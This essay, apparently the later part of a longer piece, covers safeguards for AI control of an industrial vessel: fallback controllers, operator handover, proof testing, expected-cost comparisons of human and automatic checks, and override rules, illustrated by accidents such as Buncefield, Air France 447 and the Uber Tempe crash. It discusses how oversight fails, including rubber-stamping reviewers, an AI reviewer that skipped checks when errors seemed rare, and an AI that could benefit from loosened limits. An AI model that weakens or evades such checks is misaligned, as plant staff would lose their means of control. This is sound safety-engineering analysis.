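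These figures allow a rough estimate of how much risk a false trip adds. Suppose a trip on the vessel stops the whole plant and each restart takes a day. If that day carries five to nine times the normal risk, three false trips a year add as much risk as 12 to 24 extra days of normal running, or 3% to 7% of a year's total. A trip that prevents a real overflow is worth this added risk, but a needless one makes the plant less safe and loses production.

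*Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), explains why restarting a plant is dangerous. Continuous plants start up so rarely that staff get little practice, and many of the steps are manual. Valves may be in the wrong position, and workers may be tired and under pressure to resume production. AIChE (2024) adds that an emergency stop can leave valves and equipment in a different condition from a normal stop. It calls for a review of the plant's readiness before restarting after any kind of shutdown.

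Installing new controls can make a restart more dangerous. In 2008, a Bayer CropScience pesticide unit in West Virginia restarted after a long outage during which the company upgraded the control system and replaced a vessel. The new vessel exploded and two people died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and that operators had too little training on the new system. A plant that adds an AI and its fallback during a single outage runs a similar risk.

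Switching to a baseline controller keeps the plant running, so it doesn't need a restart. This is the main reason to prefer it to a shutdown when either would prevent the accident.

### Handing control to a person

Some systems respond to trouble by disconnecting the automation and handing control to the operator. Bainbridge explained in 1983 that this is a poor plan because designers automate the tasks they understand, which leaves the operator with the hardest cases. The automation also does the routine work that would have kept the operator in practice.

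Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners tend to make it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automated plant for years may control it like a beginner. If the process starts to swing after they take over, they have to work out whether the plant has a fault or their own corrections are too strong. They also need more skill than usual, because if the automation has just failed, something is probably wrong with the process.

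The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If the vessel's automation hands over control at 3.85 m with the worst command in force, the operator has only three minutes to understand the process and respond.

The experiments on handover are less clear than the argument against it, so the case against it depends a good deal on evidence from accidents. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young in which people did better with manual control of a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. Ephrath and Young also commented that people need time to shift from monitoring to controlling. The nuclear simulator study by Jamieson and Skraaning found no measurable harm to the handling of failures.

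### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed sensors. The captain was resting when the readings conflicted and the autopilot disconnected, so two copilots had to fly by hand.

According to the final report by France's air accident investigator, BEA, the pilot at the controls then made large movements and pulled the nose up. In less than a minute, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. It stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

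The original fault, a wrong airspeed on the left-hand display, lasted only 29 seconds. A stall warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Neither had practised flying by hand or following the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude in a real aircraft. BEA concluded that the safety model had assumed crews would keep control at first and then quickly diagnose the fault. This crew did neither, and BEA noted that other crews had also repeatedly failed to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

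The handover was also badly designed. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed but did not clearly tell the pilots about it. The disagreement had switched off some of the aircraft's automatic protection, including the part that normally prevents a stall, and the pilots had to take over using instruments they could not trust.

In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate manslaughter, after a lower court acquitted them in 2023. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), the appeals court held them "solely and entirely responsible", and both companies said they would appeal.

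The vessel's operator could be in a similar position if the level gauges disagreed and the logic simply disconnected the AI. Few plants give an operator less than a minute to respond, though, and one crash cannot show how often handovers fail. As well as closing the inlet, the logic should display why it disconnected the AI, with a message such as "AI disconnected: level gauges disagree".

If the baseline controller can keep the level steady, the operator does not have to take over at the moment of failure. They can spend half an hour studying recent trends before deciding whether to change anything. Handing control to the operator is much safer after the baseline controller has taken over than as the fallback itself.

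### Losing a skill, or never learning it

There is little direct evidence that working with AI erodes people's skills, and what exists comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured it. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres began using an AI detection aid, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without the aid in the three months after.

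The drop is large for such a short time, but it may have other causes. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so differences in patients or season may have contributed. Finding a growth on a screen is also a different skill from controlling a plant.

New staff may be a bigger problem. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, where someone loses an ability they already have, from never-skilling, where they don't gain it because the AI does the work that would have taught them. An operator who joins a plant after the AI is installed may never control the process long enough to learn how it behaves. Bainbridge raised the same concern about earlier automation, which relied on former manual operators, because the next generation could not be expected to have their skills. The vessel's handover might work well in the AI's first year,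 then get worse as experienced operators retire.

### How a fallback stops working unnoticed

Equipment that rarely has to act can fail without anyone noticing. The tank that overflowed at Buncefield in 2005 had an independent high-level switch, but it did not work. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, technicians tested the switch by raising a lever. Afterwards, a padlock had to hold the lever level, because the switch could not work if the lever dropped. The supplier had not explained this, and the maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. The switch could therefore pass its test and then be disabled when someone let go of the lever.

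The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that the maintenance tests indicated the switch worked, while the operating staff said it did not. Other safeguards were also missing. The site had used another busy petrol tank for at least nine months without a high-level switch. The control screen showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know this.

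Bypasses are another common weakness. Staff need to be able to disable a safeguard for repairs or in some emergencies, but this means they can also disable it at other times. Clarke describes a 2004 accident at a Formosa Plastics factory in Illinois, where an interlock prevented operators from opening the bottom valve of a reactor under pressure. The factory kept air hoses for overriding the interlock in an emergency. An operator cleaning one reactor apparently went to the wrong one, overrode its interlock and released a cloud of flammable gas. The explosion killed five people.

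Staff may also move a limit to stop nuisance trips. Suppose the vessel's fallback keeps triggering needlessly at 3.85 m and someone raises the limit to 3.92 m. The needless trips stop, but the level can rise another 7.5 cm while the baseline controller takes over, which would bring it to 3.995 m, half a centimetre below the rim. The safety instrumented system would trip first, at 3.95 m, so the fallback would no longer be useful. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change the alarm settings, although investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident.

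The baseline controller can also become unsuitable for the plant. If engineers fit an inlet valve that passes twice as much liquid at any given opening, the controller's corrections become twice as strong and the level may swing. If they retrain the AI on data from the new valve, it will control the level well, and they may not discover the problem until the AI disconnects and the baseline controller takes over.

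Even the condition of idle equipment can change. Clarke describes a spare heat exchanger at a Williams plant in Louisiana that had been out of use for 16 months. During that time, propane had leaked in or entered through a valve someone had opened by mistake. When a supervisor brought the exchanger into service in 2013, hot water heated the trapped propane and the exchanger burst about three minutes later, killing two people.

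### Keeping the fallback in working order

A proof test checks whether a safeguard would work if the plant needed it. For a fault that only a test can reveal, engineers use a simple approximation:

average probability of failure on demand = failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

Suppose a hidden fault disables the vessel's fallback once every 20 years on average. The probability of failure on demand is 2.5% with a test every year and about 12% with a test every five years. If nobody ever tests the fallback, there is a 63% chance that it has failed by the end of the twentieth year. Bypassing the fallback for one week a year adds about 2 percentage points to the probability of failure on demand, almost as much as hidden faults contribute under yearly testing.

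The calculation assumes that the test finds every fault and leaves the equipment working, which was not true at Buncefield. A good test on the vessel would cover the whole chain from the gauge to the valve. During a planned outage, staff could fill the vessel slowly to 3.85 m and check whether the logic disconnects the AI and the inflow falls. A second person should then confirm that every lever, setting and bypass is back in its normal position.

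Gill-Lakhowal also recommends withdrawing an autonomous system's authority at random points and comparing the result with the approved plan. On the vessel, engineers could disconnect the AI while the level is steady, while it is rising and just after a large change in outflow. These tests would reveal a poor transfer that a test at a steady 2.0 m would miss.

The plant should also run without the AI at planned times. One eight-hour shift a month takes up about 1% of the year and shows whether the baseline controller still suits the plant. Each of the five operators would work two or three of these shifts a year. They need to set the inflow by hand for part of each one, because watching the baseline controller gives them no practice at manual control. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible.

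A simulator is also the right place to practise emergencies. Clarke recommends testing operators every year on emergency procedures, including restarts and the loss of power or other utilities, and drilling each operator on every main scenario at least once every three years. Someone who may have to take over from an AI needs at least this much practice, since Bridges and colleagues count an operator's response as a protection layer only if the operator practises it every year.

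Finally, the plant needs a log of every fallback and bypass. At Buncefield, the tank's level gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle, which seemed to fix the problem. None of the 14 failures were in the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was sticking.

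The vessel's logic can avoid this problem by automatically recording each switch, with the time, the trigger, the level and the AI's last command. An engineer should then note whether the switch was necessary. If the same trigger causes three needless switches in a month, the engineer should look for the cause before anyone changes the limit. Each bypass needs a named person, a reason and an expiry time. If a bypass expires at the end of the shift unless the next supervisor renews it, a forgotten one would last hours rather than nine months.

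## Comparing the two safeguards by expected cost

Even a well-maintained fallback will miss some bad commands and block some good ones, and so will an operator. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by working out what each would cost on average over many decisions. Adding the cost of checking to their criterion gives:

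expected cost = p × miss rate × loss + (1 − p) × false-stop rate × cost of a stop + cost of checking

- **p** is the share of AI decisions that are bad.
- **Miss rate** is the share of those bad decisions that the check lets through.
- **Loss** is the average harm from a bad decision that gets through.
- **False-stop rate** is the share of good decisions that the check blocks.
- **Cost of a stop** is the lost production from blocking a good decision, plus any danger in stopping and restarting.
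- **Cost of checking** is mainly the operator's time.

### One recommendation on the vessel

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the AI's recommendations is bad, as before, and each bad one that gets through costs $10 million. With no check, the average loss is $1,000 per recommendation. Blocking a good recommendation costs $5,000, a human review costs $20, and an automatic check costs almost nothing to run. These figures and the error rates in the table are invented.

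| Check | Missed errors | False stops | Checking | Total per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic (misses 5%, wrongly stops 0.2%) | $50 | $10 | $0 | $60 |
| Attentive reviewer (misses 2%, wrongly stops 0.1%) | $20 | $5 | $20 | $45 |
| Rubber-stamping reviewer (misses 50%, wrongly stops 0.1%) | $500 | $5 | $20 | $525 |

The reviewer costs $25 plus $10 for each percentage point of the miss rate, so the two checks cost the same at a miss rate of 3.5%. A reviewer who is attentive most of the time can easily exceed that rate. If the same person alternates between the two kinds of reviewing in the table, 15 minutes of rubber-stamping in an eight-hour shift is enough to eliminate the reviewer's cost advantage over the automatic check.

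Showing that the operators are good enough would also take a long time. To demonstrate a miss rate below 3.5% with the usual 95% confidence, they would have to catch 85 planted errors in a row. At ten planted errors a month, that would take almost nine months.

The comparison also depends on the cost of a review. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that an AI tool pays for itself even with full review if checking an answer costs much less than producing it, but not if it costs nearly as much. On the vessel, the attentive reviewer is cheaper than the automatic check only if a review costs less than $35. If the operator had to work out the right inflow from scratch at a cost of $200, the total would be $225.

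### Using both checks

If either check can stop a recommendation, a bad one gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, the miss rates multiply, so the automatic check and the attentive reviewer together miss 5% × 2% = 0.1% of bad recommendations, which costs $1. The false stops add up to about 0.3%, or $15, and the review still costs $20. The total is $36, less than for either check alone.

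With the rubber-stamping reviewer, the combined miss rate is 2.5% and the total expected cost is $60. The automatic check alone has the same total, so adding this reviewer saves nothing. The automatic check leaves an expected loss of $50, and the review costs $25, including its false stops. To lower the total, the reviewer therefore has to catch more than half of the errors that the automatic check misses.

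*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for when a person should check data that software has read from a document. Review is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. The paper notes that a real calculation may also need to allow for delays, differences between reviewers, and correlated errors, where the person and the software tend to get the same cases wrong.

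If the reviewer misses everything that the automatic check misses, the combined cost rises to $85. The plant then pays $25 more than for the automatic check alone and prevents no additional losses. This can happen even if the reviewer catches 98% of the errors that the automatic check catches. Such a reviewer would do well on a test made up of obvious errors, so the planted errors should include some that pass the automatic limits.

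Nuclear safety analysts estimate correlated errors with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which has five levels of dependence between one human error and the next. Each level has an equation for how much the first error raises the chance of the second. THERP was not designed for an automatic check followed by a person, but applying its equations to that case gives an idea of how quickly the benefit of the second check disappears as dependence increases.

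| Dependence | Share of the automatic check's misses that the reviewer also misses | Cost of using both |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2% | $36 |
| Low | 7% | $38 |
| Moderate | 16% | $43 |
| High | 51% | $61 |
| Complete | 100% | $85 |

In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park question the basis for the values in these equations. So although the table is a reason to measure the dependence in a particular plant, it can't replace that measurement.

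### Why people and machines miss the same errors

The most obvious cause is a shared sensor. The gauge that stuck at Buncefield supplied both the control room display and three alarms. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, none of the alarms could sound because the reading stayed below every alarm level. Staff habitually waited for alarms, so the supervisor did not realise the tank was still filling.

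Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the problem because they saw the cloud of vapour. They alerted staff, but by then the tank had overflowed. The gauge system could have helped earlier. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes how operators could enter the movement they expected in a tank, and the system could raise an alarm if the level behaved differently. Nobody appears to have set this up correctly for the tank that night.

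Shared assumptions can have the same effect as shared sensors. If the engineer who wrote the vessel's limits assumed that every delivery contains the right liquid, and the operator's checklist is based on the same assumption, neither check will catch a wrong delivery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They were confident in their reviews but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Similarly, an operator who only confirms that the proposed inflow is within its permitted range repeats a test the software has already done.

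The automatic check can also cause automation bias. In breast cancer screening, software can mark suspicious areas on an X-ray. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe how people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when the software is wrong. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that people search the marked area first and the rest of the image less thoroughly. A message such as "within limits" on the vessel's approval screen could have a similar effect, so it should appear only after the operator has decided.

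Working conditions are another common cause. Boring, at Idaho National Laboratory, argues that human errors occur together because the same conditions produce them, not because one error leads to another. Shared conditions may also make a person and a machine fail together. During a start-up after repairs, the operator is busy, the instruments may be out of adjustment and the limits may not suit the unusual flows. Both miss rates rise together, so multiplying their yearly averages makes the combination look safer than it is.

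### How the answer changes with the risk and the loss

The choice depends mainly on p multiplied by the loss, so a tenfold rise in either has nearly the same effect. The next table keeps p at 1 in 10,000 and varies the loss. Its last row uses the damage from Buncefield, which Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts at more than $1.6 billion.

| Loss from one missed error | Automatic check | Attentive reviewer | Both, independent errors | Both, reviewer misses whatever the automatic check misses |
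|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $15 | $27 | $35 | $40 |
| $10 million | $60 | $45 | $36 | $85 |
| $100 million | $510 | $225 | $45 | $535 |
| $1.6 billion | $8,010 | $3,225 | $195 | $8,035 |

For a $1 million loss, the automatic check is the cheapest choice however good the reviewer is, because the review alone costs more than the automatic check and its errors combined. For very large losses, the $25 cost of a review hardly matters. At the scale of Buncefield, a second check saves more than $7,800 per recommendation if it is independent, but nothing if it repeats the first check's mistakes. A plant with a hazard that large could justify spending a lot on a separate sensor for the reviewer.

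The cost of a false stop can also change whether the automatic check is worth adding. For a $10 million loss, adding the check to an attentive reviewer is worthwhile only if a false stop costs less than $9,500. A false stop that shuts down the whole plant for a day could cost far more. Switching to a baseline controller that keeps the vessel running might cost much less than $5,000.

A better AI can raise the cost of human review, because people tend to check less as errors become rarer. Suppose engineers improve the vessel's AI so that only 1 recommendation in 100,000 is bad. The reviewer's cost falls from $45 to $27 if they stay attentive, but rises to $75 if they start approving recommendations without checking them. The cost of the automatic check falls from $60 to $15 whatever the operator does.

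*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar pattern in an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked figures in financial statements. The researchers told it the error rate and the costs. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either none of the figures or all nine. It switched from none to all nine at an error rate between 2% and 5%, close to the point where a full check became worth its cost. People may switch less sharply. A plant that replaces its human reviewer with a second AI can't assume that the new reviewer will keep checking when errors are rare.

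### Relaxing one check because the other exists

When a plant has both safeguards, the best setting for the automatic one depends on the operator. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled an operator and an automatic alarm as two imperfect detectors whose errors are partly correlated. They found that the best alarm setting for the pair differs from the best setting for the alarm alone, and that designers could improve performance considerably by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

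On the vessel, suppose engineers relax the automatic check so that it wrongly stops only 0.02% of good recommendations but misses 20% of bad ones. Used alone, the check would cost $201 per recommendation instead of $60. If the attentive reviewer also checks each recommendation, and the two make errors independently, the combined cost would be $30 instead of $36, because the reviewer catches most of the additional misses and the plant has fewer false stops. But if the reviewer is rubber-stamping, the combined cost would rise from $60 to $126.

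Uber's self-driving division took a similar risk. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the US transport accident investigator's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

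The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

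The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash. This operator had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had a camera facing the operator, which gave it evidence about the quality of its human safeguard, but it rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

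At least one safeguard was missing for reasons other than worry about false alarms. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system, which was switched off during automated driving because the two radar systems might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulations assumed ideal sensors.

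The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable in a system that still produced errors, but found that Uber had removed protection without adequately replacing it. After the crash, Uber phased out the delay, changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and brought back the second operator. It also installed cameras that raise an alert when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

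The crash is evidence both for human checks and against relying on them. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, but Uber had trained its operators to be prepared for them. An attentive operator would probably have caught an error that the automatic system was not designed to recognise.

### Where the calculation is unreliable

Few plants have figures for the rates the formula requires. The vessel's engineers would need about 30,000 consecutive good recommendations to show that no more than 1 in 10,000 is bad. Collecting them would take about ten months, and somebody would have to confirm that each was good. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take about 86 years. Retraining the AI could make the earlier evidence out of date. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) quotes a related remark Sheridan made in 2002, that the data needed to compare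 people with machines depend on the context and are mostly unavailable.

Engineers can still do the calculation with a range of values. If the automatic check is cheaper at every plausible miss rate, they don't need a precise figure. If the cheaper safeguard at a 2% miss rate is different from the one at 10%, they know to measure the miss rate first.

An average rate can also hide differences between situations. Inagaki calculated the expected loss when an engine alert sounds during take-off and the pilot has only a second or two to decide whether to stop. If the aircraft is well below the speed at which stopping becomes unsafe, the pilot should make the decision. If it is very close to that speed and the pilot might hesitate, the computer should make it. In between, who should decide depends on the situation. The vessel needs separate calculations for levels of 2.0 m and 3.8 m, since the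 operator's miss rate will be much higher when little time is left.

Catastrophic losses are a more basic problem, because an average treats a tiny chance of disaster as equivalent to a small regular expense. Suppose the vessel's safety instrumented system stops 99 out of 100 overflows that the other checks miss. The average loss from a missed error falls from $10 million to $100,000. The expected cost per recommendation is now $10 with no other check and $10.50 with the automatic check, so having no check is cheaper on average. But the automatic check would reduce overflows from about one every 29 years to about one every 570 years, for an additional expected cost of $17,500 a year.

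Many people would pay that to avoid an overflow that could kill someone or bankrupt the company. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One practical approach is to set a maximum acceptable frequency for the accident, then use expected cost to choose among the designs that meet it.

The formula also does not account for who is responsible. A company may want a named person to approve certain decisions even if that person catches few errors, and the formula can at least be used to calculate what this would cost. On the vessel, reviewing all 35,000 recommendations a year costs up to $875,000, including false stops. But requiring a named person's approval does not make the check effective. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's failure to pay attention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision and risk assessment as contributing factors.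 A plant that makes operators responsible for errors they have little chance of catching exposes them to blame without making the vessel safer.

Finally, measured miss rates cover only the errors that someone thought to test. Suppose 10% of the vessel's bad recommendations are of kinds that nobody anticipated, and the automatic check misses all of them. Its real miss rate is then 14.5%, and its real cost is $155 per recommendation, not $60. If an attentive reviewer catches half of these unanticipated errors, using both checks costs about $86. Adding the review then saves $69 per recommendation, compared with $24 in the original calculation.

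Nobody can measure in advance what share of errors will fall outside the hazards engineers have listed, and a high guess could justify almost any human check. Past incident records offer some evidence, because engineers can count how many bad recommendations fell outside the listed hazards and how many of those an operator stopped before the automatic protection acted. If operators stopped none of them, the plant has little reason to expect its reviewers to catch unlisted errors.

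## Dividing decisions between people and automatic limits

Engineers can settle many cases without calculating an expected cost, by asking four questions about each decision an AI might make:

1. Is there time for a person to check or correct the decision before any harm occurs?
2. Can engineers write the danger as a limit on something the plant measures?
3. Can the plant undo the action before it does harm?
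4. Does a safe fallback exist?

Human approval is possible only if the answer to the first question is yes, and direct AI control is possible only if the answers to the other three are yes. If a decision meets both conditions, the plant can use the cheaper safeguard or both. If it meets neither, the AI should not make the decision, and the plant has to rely on a conventional trip or a design change, such as a larger vessel.

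The table applies the questions to five decisions on the original vessel and the plant around it.

| Decision | Time for a person? | Danger as a limit? | Can be undone? | Safe fallback? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim the inlet valve | Yes | Yes, flow and level | Yes | Yes, the baseline controller | The AI, within limits |
| Restart a unit | Yes | Only partly | Less with each step | Only in the early steps | A supervisor, in stages |
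| Raise a limit | Yes | No | The setting can, an overflow can't | The change weakens it | An engineer and a second person |
| Bypass an interlock | Usually | No | The bypass can, an accident can't | The change removes it | A named person, for a fixed time |
| Schedule maintenance | Yes, days | Partly, as a latest date | Until the work is overdue | Yes, the existing schedule | A planner, from the AI's draft |

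Trimming the valve is the easiest case. The worst command adds 0.5 cubic metres in a minute, and holding the inflow below normal by the same amount for another minute removes it. In the faster variant, a person has no time to intervene, but the answers to the other questions are still yes. The AI can control that valve too, as long as the plant does not count the operator as a safeguard.

A restart can wait, so asking for approval only delays production. An interlock can confirm that the drain is closed, but not that the repair crew reconnected the right pipe. The steps also get harder to reverse as the restart proceeds. Draining cold liquid is simple, but a reaction that has begun may not stop when operators try to stop it. A supervisor should therefore separately approve the filling, the heating and the first addition of anything reactive.

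An AI trained to keep the flow smooth should have no means of changing the vessel's limit, even though raising it looks like a small adjustment that is easy to reverse. A higher limit would make the AI's task easier, because every extra centimetre gives it another 0.1 cubic metres to work with. Before anyone raises the limit, an engineer should recalculate the response time and a second person should check the result.

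People can also disable an automatic safeguard without realising it. NRC's *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978) describes two events in which staff at nuclear plants overrode a signal so that they could ventilate the containment, the building around the reactor. The override unintentionally stopped the ventilation valves from closing automatically. The control room had no continuous indication of the problem, and the operators did not know about it. One company discovered it in July 1978, nearly three months after it began, while reviewing its procedures. Any bypass on the vessel should stay visible on the operator's screen for as long as it lasts.

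The harm from a bad maintenance schedule doesn't show on any gauge, so maintenance is less safe to leave to an AI than it seems. If the AI postpones the yearly test of the vessel's fallback by six months, the fallback's average probability of failure on demand rises from 2.5% to 3.75%, while the plant runs exactly as before. Software can reject any date later than the test deadline, but the planner still has to judge whether the AI has put off the right jobs.

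### Who wins a conflict

The operator, the AI and the automatic protection will sometimes conflict, so the plant should decide beforehand which takes priority. On the vessel, the safety instrumented system has the highest priority, followed by the fallback limits, the operator and finally the AI. If the operator approves an inflow outside the fallback limits, the valve doesn't move. If two operators disagree about whether to disconnect the AI, it is disconnected and stays off until someone deliberately gives it control again.

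A common rule expresses the same order more simply by letting anyone stop the AI but nobody quickly override a protective limit. This is because wrongly stopping the AI does less harm than wrongly overriding a limit. Stopping an AI that is working correctly hands the vessel to the baseline controller and loses some efficiency. But if someone overrides the trip at 3.95 m because they believe the gauge is wrong, and the gauge is right, the vessel overflows in one minute, or in six seconds in the faster variant.

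People outside the control room should also be able to stop the AI. A worker at the loading bay who sees the wrong liquid arrive may be the only person with a reason to do so.

### Three Mile Island and the right to override

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater and shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The emergency cooling pumps started automatically. But the operators did not know the valve was open, and their instruments showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. Their training had warned them against overfilling the system, so within minutes they cut back the emergency flow. The water fell below the top of the core, and about half the core melted. If they had left the pumps running, the reactor would probably have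 escaped serious damage.

The accident is a strong argument against quick overrides because the operators were trying to protect the plant. Their reason seemed good but was based on a misleading reading, so a rule that lets people override protection when they are confident would not have stopped them.

The US regulator, NRC, changed its instructions to other plants as it worked through this problem. *IE Bulletin No. 79-05* (1979), issued on 1 April, told plants to make sure operators did not override automatic safety actions "without sufficient cause". Four days later, *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) left out the exception. In a further bulletin, NRC attributed the core damage to "apparent operational errors" and asked for a careful review of plant conditions before any override.

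The most useful wording is in NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 79-06A* (14 April 1979), which allowed an override only if leaving the safety equipment running would make the plant unsafe. It also told staff not to act on a single reading when others could confirm it. At Three Mile Island, the pressure in the cooling system was low while the pressuriser level was high, so checking the pressure would have given the operators reason to doubt the level reading.

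People need much more freedom to add protection than to remove it. In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey signaled a reactor to shut down, but both circuit breakers that should have released the control rods stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, from What is Nuclear, attributes the failure to a worn mechanism that jammed after poor maintenance.

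The automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier. Nobody noticed that the breakers had not responded to the automatic signal, because an operator had ordered a shutdown at almost the same moment. A good human response can therefore hide a broken safeguard. The follow-up actions in NRC's *Issue 75* include a review after every trip and testing after maintenance.

An automatic protection can itself be dangerous. The Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018 had flown the evening before with the same kind of false sensor reading. The crew on that earlier flight switched off the motor that MCAS, the automatic protection, was using to push the nose down, and they landed safely. If overrides had been strictly banned, they would probably have crashed.

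Unlike an aircraft in mid-air, the vessel can wait with its inlet closed while someone confirms a reading. If a faulty gauge causes the inlet to close, the plant loses about ten minutes of production while two people compare a second gauge with the flow readings, but nothing overflows. The rule against quick overrides therefore suits protective actions that leave the plant in a safe state. Where the protective action could itself cause harm, engineers should write the exception in advance and specify which second instrument has to agree.

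### ENEOS Materials: two valves in a chemical plant

The AI at ENEOS Materials does work much like trimming the vessel's inlet valve. It controls a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column's liquid level affects product quality, and sudden weather changes disturb that level. According to Control Global, conventional controllers had not fully solved the problem, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They were trying to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam.

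The project began in August 2020 with Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems. The companies used reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from a score for its results. They introduced it in stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and the AI learned on it.
2. They compared the AI's choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. Yokogawa (2022) lists the satisfaction of veteran operators among the tests. If engineers found the AI's behaviour hard to explain, they sent it back for more training.
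3. For six months the AI only recommended settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI moved the valves itself for 35 days. No operator had to take over, and all the product met its specification.

The AI had to stay within rule-based limits, and the plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks. Operators could disconnect the AI at any time, but they weren't always sure of this. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. There was probably time for a call on a column that people used to adjust every 15 minutes, but there would not be on the faster vessel, so operators need to know beforehand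 that they can disconnect the AI without asking.

The six-month approval period probably produced more evidence about the AI than the 35-day trial of direct control. If the AI made a recommendation every 15 minutes, operators saw about 17,500 in six months. If none was bad, the true rate of bad recommendations was probably below 1 in 5,800. At the same pace, the AI would have made about 3,400 decisions in the 35-day trial, and if none was bad, the rate was probably below about 1 in 1,100. Both estimates assume that someone would have noticed a bad decision, and the companies do not report how many recommendations the operators rejected.

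Six months also can't cover a full year of weather. The companies continued the test for about a year, through temperature changes of around 40°C, before ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control, counting only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level. By 2026 the AI had been in routine use for more than four years, and ENEOS had attributed no problems to the model.

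Yokogawa's accounts of what happened after the first trial don't fully agree. In its customer interview, Yokogawa describes a new, more stable version of the AI that began work in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during such a shutdown. If the model did change, the six months of approval and the 35-day trial tested the earlier version.

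The fallback may be weaker than it sounds. Staff told Yokogawa they weren't worried because they could stop the AI and return to normal operation. But normal operation meant adjusting these two valves by hand, because the conventional controls couldn't do it well enough. The fallback is therefore presumably a person, who may be out of practice after four years, a risk Bainbridge warned about. ENEOS could test this by running the column by hand for one shift a month.

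All the evidence comes from ENEOS, which uses the system, and Yokogawa, which sells it. Control Global produced its article with Yokogawa's support and based it on a talk at Yokogawa's own conference. Japan's economy ministry subsidised the first trial, but the subsidy doesn't count as an independent evaluation. The long period of use is good evidence that the AI does its normal job, but it is much weaker evidence about the safeguards without a count of how often operators or limits had to intervene.

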